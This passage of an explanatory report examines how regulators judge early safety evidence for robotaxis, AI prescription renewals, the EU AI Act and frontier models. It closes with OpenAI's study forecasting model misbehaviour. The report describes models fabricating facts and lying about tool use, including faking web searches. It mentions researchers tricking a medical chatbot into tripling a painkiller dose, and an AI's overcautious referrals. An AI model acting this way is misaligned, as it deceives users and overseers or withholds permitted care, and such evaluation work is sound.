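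Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers on comparable roads had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The severity of seven Waymo crashes was unknown, but if all seven had caused injuries, the injury crash rate would still have been about 72 percent lower.

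Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3 percent higher than the human one according to the study, or 4 percent according to Collision Repair Mag. But that rate came from only two crashes in about 555,000 miles, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The first figure was too noisy to justify a city's refusing to let Waymo expand.

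Other companies publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate such rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually the one in front. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' written reports. Its mistakes probably make the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it is, but the turning result is harder to verify. A different mix of crashes also doesn't show that driverless cars crash less often overall.

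### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

The rule of three gives the number of miles a fleet must drive without a death before anyone can claim its death rate is below that of human drivers. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4, which gives a similar distance of 214 to 273 million miles.

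But these rates count people killed on all roads, while a robotaxi company counts how often its cars are in a fatal crash on city streets. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million. The distance needed is then

$$n \approx \frac{3}{2.2/100\ \text{million}} \approx 136 \text{ million miles.}$$

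Waymo has driven twice that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes that other drivers set off. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Each fatal crash raises the distance needed, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 after one, 6.30 after two and 7.75 after three.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
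|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

With two fatal crashes, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be just too few for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles, so it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

These distances are also minimums. If a company's cars had half the human rate of fatal crashes, they would have only a 22 percent chance of driving the first 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The company would have to drive nearly 900 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of proving the improvement.

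Waymo also gathered indirect evidence by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would avoid the mistakes that kill people now, but reconstructing human drivers' crashes cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

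### From minor crashes to severe ones

Fewer minor crashes should mean fewer deaths when the same error can cause either a minor crash or a fatal one, depending on speed or luck. For example, a robotaxi that misjudges a gap at a junction may lose a wing mirror or kill a cyclist. But the number of times other drivers bump into stopped robotaxis is a poor guide to the risk to pedestrians.

Speeding and drinking also make human drivers' crashes more likely to kill. Teoh told Claims Journal (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026) that Waymo's cars don't get drunk or distracted and, as far as the institute knows, don't speed. The human ratio of minor to severe crashes may therefore not apply to them. In Waymo's benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 causes a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 severe ones,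 but there were only about 3. Some of this gap exists because Waymo counts every alleged injury, however slight. Its cars are also often empty (31 of the 64 in Teoh and colleagues' study), so there are fewer people to hurt. Jang attributes about 42 percent of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes to empty cars.

A better way to predict deaths is to consider each type of crash separately and combine the results, much as a surrogate index combines several early metrics. The reductions below come from Waymo's data to June 2026, and the shares of fatal collisions come from Schwall and colleagues.

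| Type of crash | Share of US fatal collisions | Waymo's reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 33% | 90% |
| Leaving the road, hitting an object or rolling over | 27% | 97% |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 24% | 96% |
| Head-on | 9% | 31% (airbag crashes only) |
| Rear-end | 5% | 48% |

Weighting the reduction in each crash type by that type's share of fatal collisions predicts about 86 percent fewer fatal crashes. The head-on reduction is very uncertain because it compares 9 crashes with an expected 13, but setting it to zero would lower the total only to about 83 percent. The estimate depends more on the assumption that, within each type, Waymo prevents the same proportion of fatal crashes as of milder ones. The fall in serious injuries suggests that the proportion is at least as high for fatal crashes. However, the calculation covers only the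 kinds of crash that human drivers already have.

### California's permits and the Cruise crash

Two California agencies control the stages of deployment. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Companies must report collisions, but neither agency sets a maximum crash rate for a fleet.

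Rules that the DMV proposed in 2025 would require at least 50,000 test miles before a car moves to the next stage. That distance can reveal major faults, but a company that drove it without an injury could still have an injury rate of 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices could give regulators evidence of dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

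On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire department had objected that the cars got in the way of emergency crews. Whether Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers depended on the benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found 59 to 64 crashes per million driverless miles for Cruise and 14 for Waymo, against 15.5 for human Uber drivers. But Kusano and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison that found 65 percent fewer crashes in Cruise's first million driverless miles than in the ride-hailing cars with recording equipment. Cruise's higher rate than Waymo's was a warning sign, since both companies had to report even slight contacts. However, Cruise's rate was based on less than a million miles and mostly minor crashes, so it couldn't show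 how likely the cars were to injure someone badly.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

No crash rate could have predicted this. It would have been counted as a single crash started by another driver, and the usual categories describe how vehicles collide but leave out what they do afterwards. Engineers might have found the fault by testing how the car behaves with a person underneath it.

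Cruise's disclosure was a separate failure. Its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out when they met regulators, and the company's first report to NHTSA left it out. The DMV said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

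Every driverless crash rate relies on reports written by the companies. Even an honest report can mislead, as Jang found when a language model read the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model concluded this from the company's text in only 7. Regulators can reduce their dependence on these reports by demanding the full video and sensor data from serious crashes.

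### Dangerous driving without a crash

Waymo's good averages have also hidden faults. Its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal because children may be crossing the road. By December 2025, the Austin school district had counted about 20 cases that school year, some after Waymo changed its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a software recall that month.

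None of the cars hit a child, so these cases didn't affect the crash rate. The cases were also rare per mile, since Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin by the end of that year. But the danger to a child depends on how often the cars fail to stop when they meet a stopped school bus, which a rate per mile doesn't measure. Regulators would need to know how many stopped buses the cars had met, and how often human drivers pass stopped buses.

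The averages excluded freeways. Waymo offered freeway rides before pausing them in May 2026, but its crash comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful estimate. Teoh and colleagues also left freeways out, although 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. A passenger therefore could not assume that the 95 percent reduction applied to freeway rides.

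### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, delaying their release leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing cars that were 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more over several decades in some, because the benefit starts sooner and the cars keep improving. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, similarly complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

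The weak point in RAND's argument is its assumption that we can know the cars are safer. If 40,000 people a year die on US roads and driverless cars take over a tenth of the driving, a 10 percent difference in safety means 400 fewer or 400 more deaths a year, depending on whether the cars are safer or more dangerous. To have a good chance of proving that its cars have a 10 percent lower rate of fatal crashes, a company would need to drive them about 27 billion miles, which it could do only after the wide release that the evidence was supposed to justify.

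Waymo's case is stronger because its measured effect is large. Waymo (2026) estimates that at 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, taking the cars off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes, if the benchmark is right. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't by itself make a service safe, because the human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. This is a reason to keep fixing faults, but not to bring human drivers back in the meantime.

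Releasing cars too early can also delay the benefits. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash was enough to shut down Cruise's programme, and that an earlier one, in which a test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, had ended Uber's. A regulator can let a service grow on streets where its record is good and hold it back on freeways or near school buses, rather than release driverless cars everywhere or ban them until they are nearly perfect. People then wait only for the parts of the service whose safety is still in doubt.

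## Rules that allow release on early evidence

California lets robotaxis carry passengers without setting a maximum crash rate or a date by which a company must prove that its cars save lives. US drug law requires more. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs on a surrogate measure alone, on condition that the maker later tests whether patients benefit. This rule has the longest record of any that allow release on early evidence, so it is a useful comparison for newer rules on AI.

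### Accelerated approval of drugs

The FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying before trials could show which drugs prolonged life. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious condition, appears to improve on existing treatments, and changes a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. For cancer drugs, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The maker may then sell the drug but has to run a confirmatory trial. The FDA grants full approval if the trial shows a benefit, and can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the maker never runs it.

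"Reasonably likely" is a far lower standard than the Prentice condition. Some surrogates that meet it will mislead, and the later confirmatory trial is meant to catch them. For years the weak point was timing, because a company earned money from the drug while its trial dragged on, and could fight a withdrawal through long hearings. Congress tightened the rule in December 2022. The FDA may now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and it sets conditions such as enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress every six months, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure.

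Most of the record on accelerated approval comes from cancer, where the FDA approves each use of a drug (an indication) separately. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 167 indications that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 (61 percent) had full approval, 31 (19 percent) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20 percent) still had no final decision. Full approval took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years, but a quarter of the withdrawals took more than 7.5 years.

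A drug can receive full approval without evidence that it prolongs life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examined 90 indications approved between 2012 and 2020. There was evidence of longer survival for 27, no such evidence for 30, and the answer was unknown for 33. The FDA treated the benefit as verified for 51 indications, so at least 24 of those lacked evidence of longer survival.

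In a confirmatory trial, the FDA can accept results other than longer survival, such as a longer time before the cancer grows. A drug may ease symptoms without extending life, and survival is hard to compare when patients in the control group switch to the new drug as soon as their cancer progresses. But the time until a cancer grows is also a surrogate, and in colorectal cancer its link with survival weakened as treatments changed. A confirmatory trial that relies on it replaces a weak surrogate with a better one but doesn't show whether the drug extends life.

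Disappointing results also take longer to arrive. According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, drugs that prolonged survival reached full approval in a median of 2.15 years, while the others took 3.70 years. This may be partly because large benefits show up sooner. The drugs that stay on the market longest on early evidence tend to be the weaker ones, so a regulator should treat a long wait for further results as mild evidence against a product.

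### Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. A 2024 state law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI service. For Doctronic, the office suspended the rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. Federal law is also an obstacle, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

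The patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The software checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions, and is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

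Doctronic's early evidence came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. In its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2 percent of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed the state. But urgent-care doctors mostly treat new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on what has changed since the patient last saw a clinician.

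The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with doctors, technical success |
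| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Also how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10 percent of renewals each month | Also patient satisfaction and speed |

Press accounts of the quotas differ. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, puts the first quota at 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a much stricter test.

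The contract lists these measures without pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase, which leaves the judgement to officials. Utah's second renewal pilot, with Legion, a company that handles only psychiatric drugs, has pass marks. The department requires Legion's system to agree with doctors on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000.

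In May, Utah published Doctronic's results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. The first or second doctor accepted 97 percent of the recommendations. The AI referred the remaining 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31 percent of these referrals overcautious.

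By Legion's standard, 91 percent would clearly fail. But State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, a doctor doing the AI's job would have failed too. Doctors may agree more often on Legion's narrower list of drugs, but a regulator should still find out how often two doctors agree before choosing a pass mark.

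The 97 percent figure is harder to defend. Second doctors saw only the cases that a first doctor had questioned, so their opinions could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the accepted cases and questioned 9 percent of them, two doctors would have approved about 83 percent of the recommended renewals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

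Doctronic has not yet reached the second phase. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself analysed the cases where its doctors had disagreed with the AI and rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. In October 2026 doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). That month Utah announced three more health pilots and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

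### What the review quota can show

Suppose that doctors review the first 250 patients and find no serious error. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as

$$\frac{3}{250} = 1.2\%.$$

Only renewals can put a patient on the wrong drug. At the rate seen so far, 250 requests would include about 180 renewals, which raises the limit to 1.7 percent. The second phase sends renewals for 1,000 patients to pharmacies before a doctor has seen them. If that phase also passes without a serious error, the limit for all 1,250 patients falls to 0.24 percent, which would still allow 240 serious errors in a service with 100,000 patients.

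Sampling in the third phase is a weak way to detect serious errors. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error and Doctronic issued 5,000 renewals a month, a 10 percent sample would include at least one such error in about 39 percent of months, and a 5 percent sample would in about 22 percent.

A smaller quota can be reasonable when the likely errors would do little harm. One of the October pilots lets an app made by Nolla Health prescribe eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) explains that doctors review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, then review those of the next 400 patients weekly. After 100 cases without an error, the error rate could still be 3 percent, but the most likely errors cause redness or peeling. The other two companies, one of which renews prescriptions as Doctronic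 does, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

### Harms that agreement cannot reveal

All these calculations concern errors that a doctor would recognise during the review. The doctors judged Doctronic's renewals from the information the AI had gathered, so they probably missed anything it missed.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information missing from a record of dispensed prescriptions, including laboratory results, blood pressure and new diagnoses. A patient's kidney function may have declined until the usual dose of a diabetes drug is no longer safe. Someone on an antidepressant may have been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, or a hospital may have stopped a drug that the record still shows as current. The AI asks about recent changes, but patients may forget them or not know about them.

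The original list of drugs included flecainide, one of the drugs in the CAST trial. Flecainide has legitimate uses, but a patient who had a heart attack after the last prescription and didn't mention it could look stable to both the AI and the reviewing doctor. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the memorandum proposed removing flecainide and similar drugs and asking patients on blood thinners extra questions about bleeding. The state later removed one drug, according to its slides, or two, according to HealthDay.

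Some harm can build up through renewals that are each reasonable on their own. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They worried that without contact with a doctor, patients could stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years (Axios, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*, 2026). Officials refused because doctors were reviewing every renewal. That is a good defence of the first phase, but the reviews provide little evidence about what happens to a patient who goes two years without a blood test.

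Agreement on ordinary requests also doesn't measure how well a system resists deliberate misuse. Security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication. Utah's system has separate safeguards and cannot renew controlled drugs.

The pilot may also have benefits that agreement does not measure. The memorandum cites an estimate that missed medication contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If easier renewals keep people on drugs they need, the service could prevent more harm than it causes. Conventional renewals can also get little scrutiny, since busy clinics often approve them in batches and pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription from the dispensing record alone. However, the memorandum acknowledges that a full medical history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic handles. It recommended that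 Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, but not require either.

Measuring the net effect would require a comparison group. Utah could offer the service to a random half of eligible volunteers and compare hospital admissions between the groups after a year. If the service cut admissions from 10 to 9 percent, the state would need about 13,500 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. The contract does not require such a trial, although the slides list clinical trials among possible long-term models for regulation.

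### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or medical devices. The European Union's *Article 60* lets companies test such a system on real people before it goes on sale, if they have a written plan covering the test's aims, methods, population and duration. A national authority must approve the plan, but 30 days without a reply count as approval unless national law rules this out, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*. Article 60 limits a test to six months, with an extension of up to six more if the company gives notice and explains why it's needed.

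The *EU AI Act* lets authorities waive the time limit inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme similar to Utah's. An amendment to the Act, *Article 60a* (2026), lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in more regulated products, including cars and aircraft.

The limit protects people from an endless experiment, but it is too short to measure many outcomes. The Swedish mammography trial, for example, needed two years to count interval cancers.

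After a sale, the maker of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as people use it. The maker must also report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. It usually has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

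These duties do not yet fully apply. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the same amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nobody can yet compare the early evidence for these systems with later monitoring results.

Incident reports work when someone can connect a particular injury with the system. They would probably have missed the extra deaths in CAST, which looked like ordinary heart disease. Similarly, if an AI hiring tool or a medical device makes a common bad outcome slightly more common, the company monitoring it would need a comparison group to detect the increase, and the monitoring rules do not require one.

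### Thirty days with a new model

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models, concerned mainly with cybersecurity. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes the order as a voluntary partnership to find and fix weaknesses in software. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

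Mondaq reports that an earlier plan had allowed 90 days. The order disclaims any power to require a licence, but Mondaq's article argues that developers may feel they have little choice, because refusing could damage their reputation and invite scrutiny. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become the basis for stronger federal oversight.

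In a month, testers can learn a lot about what a model can do. They can give it prepared hacking tasks, try to defeat its safeguards and use it to search important software for flaws. They can also begin to fix those flaws before attackers have the model, which is a direct benefit even if the tests predict nothing.

Hacking ability is only a surrogate for the damage that attacks cause, which also depends on who obtains the model, what other tools they combine it with and how quickly defenders repair their systems. Testers cannot observe any of these factors before release. They also cannot learn much about the effects of months of ordinary use, which the order does not address.

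A longer window would help defenders finish more repairs but would do less to improve the forecast. To improve the forecast, someone has to record each model's test results and compare them with the attacks that follow. Outside researchers could not make that comparison because the tests are classified.

### Who has to prove what

The four rules differ most in what they require after release.

| | Accelerated approval | Utah's Doctronic pilot | EU AI Act | US executive order |
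|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show that the surrogate holds? | The drug maker, in a confirmatory trial | Nobody; Doctronic reports agreement with doctors | Nobody; the maker monitors performance | Nobody |
| By when? | A date set with the FDA | No date; the contract lasts 12 months and Utah can extend it once by up to 12 more | No date; monitoring lasts as long as the product is in use | No date; access lasts up to 30 days |
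| Who pays? | The maker for the trial; patients and insurers for the drug in the meantime | Doctronic for its doctors' reviews; the state for oversight | The maker for testing and monitoring; authorities for supervision | Mainly the government for testing; the developer for any delay |
| What happens if it fails? | The FDA can withdraw approval | The state can change or end the pilot at any time | The maker must correct or withdraw the product, and authorities can order this | The order gives no power to block a release |

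Only accelerated approval requires anyone to test whether early results predict later ones. Utah has the strongest power to stop, because it can end the contract for any reason, but it has not said what health result would lead it to do so.

When a surrogate fails, the people harmed also bear losses. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's contract preserves patients' legal remedies, and the memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The slides for the medical board list changes to the terms among the improvements made since then.

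### Does the drug model suit software?

The main objection is that AI systems change too quickly for confirmatory trials. A drug remains the same molecule during its trial, but an AI service that changes once a month would go through about 37 versions in the 3.1 years that a cancer drug typically takes to gain full approval. The trial's result would then apply to software that nobody uses any more, and freezing the product until the trial ended would delay repairs. People also use a general chatbot for thousands of purposes, and no single trial could cover them all.

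But frequent changes can also make early evidence obsolete. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious referrals. The 91 percent agreement would then describe the version before tuning, and the new approvals would be the ones most likely to be wrong. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello warns of such "scope creep", where a vendor may substantially change a tool after an organisation has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the original received. The state says it welcomes overcaution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

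Regulators have some ways to handle frequent changes. The 2022 law that tightened accelerated approval also lets the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, so the maker does not have to apply again for each one. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes licensing AI systems somewhat as states license doctors. Utah's slides include a version of this, with a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement. The analogy is imperfect because an update can change every patient's care overnight, much faster than a doctor's habits change.

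In some ways, a confirmatory study is more practical for software than for drugs. A company can randomly assign users to a service at little cost, keep some of them on an older version for a year, and restore that version within a day if the newer one does harm. But the study has to test something that will still apply after the software is updated. In Utah, a useful study would test whether changes that raise agreement with doctors also reduce missed doses and hospital admissions. The state could then apply the result to later versions that work in a similar way.

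An exact copy of the drug rule would have the same faults, including slow withdrawals and the use of a second surrogate to confirm the first. A better rule for AI would specify the long-run outcome, the deadline and the responsible company before the first wide release, and require less evidence where little can go wrong. It could also include a penalty that drug regulators do not have. If Doctronic reached the third phase and then missed its deadline, Utah could require a doctor to approve every renewal again, and patients would keep the service while the company finished the study.

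## OpenAI's forecasts of model misbehaviour, checked after release

OpenAI has published a comparison of forecast and actual rates of ordinary misbehaviour in ChatGPT, such as abusive replies or false claims to have finished a task. Outsiders cannot compare the US government's classified tests of new models with what happens after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, would misbehave in 20 ways, and then counted how often it did.

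### Replaying old conversations

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Researchers settle on a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and another language model uses it to label the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
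5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 categories concern content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violence. The others are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search. OpenAI made its forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the results, and applied the method to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight.

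Here the forecast and the outcome are the same measurement taken on different conversations, whereas a tumour's size and a patient's survival are different measurements. The forecast's accuracy therefore depends mainly on whether people have much the same conversations with the new model as before, and whether the simulation reproduces the conditions in which the model will work.

### Large changes and small ones

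Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the difficult prompts OpenAI already used in launch decisions. These prompts come from real conversations where earlier models had behaved badly. Nine categories had results from both methods for all three releases, making 27 comparisons.

| Real change in the rate | Comparisons | Simulation predicted the direction | Difficult prompts predicted the direction |
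|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The simulation was much better at predicting large changes, which matter most. But a developer deciding whether to move to the next stage doesn't yet know whether the real change will be large, so 74 percent is a fairer guide than 92 percent to how far to trust a forecast. The difficult prompts missed six large changes, three of which concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the difficult prompts on that subject, so they could not show a change.

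The forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which has the same title as the paper, presents the 92 percent figure as a result for GPT-5.4, but only 4 of the 13 large changes came from that release. The simulation was right about all four, and the difficult prompts were right about two.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between predicted and real rates, and a median error of a factor of 1.5, over 60 forecasts, 20 for each release. These figures make the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe answers about self-harm in about 4. Any method that accounts for such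 differences will score a high correlation. The published GPT-5.4 rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 whichever is used as the prediction.

### No better than assuming no change

Before the results were known, OpenAI had registered a test of whether the simulation would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. If the forecast rate is *p* and the graders flag *K* of *N* real replies, the forecast's penalty is

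$$-\left[\frac{K}{N}\log p+\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\log(1-p)\right].$$

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals the real rate. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, so the test did not support the claim that it was more accurate (p-value = 0.66).

A few common faults largely decided this result, because the same proportional error affects the score more when a fault is common. The simulation's best forecast was for lying about tools, which rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies against a forecast of 198. The forecast that hurt its score most was for fabricated facts, where it predicted 127 and the real rate was 322, so the old rate of 268 was closer. The effects of these two forecasts on the score nearly cancelled out. The score also ignores severity, so a false claim about a web search counts as much as help with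 violence, though a release decision should not weigh them equally.

Nine of the 20 rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and assuming no change is hard to beat when changes are that small. Among the other 11, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 8. But assuming no change requires no forecasting method, and a method that takes this much effort should do clearly better.

The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The rate under GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so a forecast that the rate would stay the same would have been off by a factor of only about three.

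The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. The only forecasts OpenAI made before the release, registered on 6 March 2026, did not significantly beat either the no-change assumption (p = 0.64) or estimates from the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). OpenAI then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. These clearly beat the estimates from the difficult prompts (p = 0.006), but after seeing the results the researchers found a mistake that had made those estimates look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. Williams and colleagues, who deserve credit for publishing all three versions, say nobody should treat the corrected result as confirmation.

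### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, and $r(5.4)$ for the real rate. Then

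$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}}_{\text{different conversations}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{unrealistic simulation}}.$$

The largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the simulation's lack of realism. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation, even though they cannot control what users will ask. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replies were generated with different software from the live product's, a mismatch OpenAI has since fixed. However, the models tested were successive models in one series. A model with new abilities could attract new kinds of request, which would increase the error from changes in what users ask.

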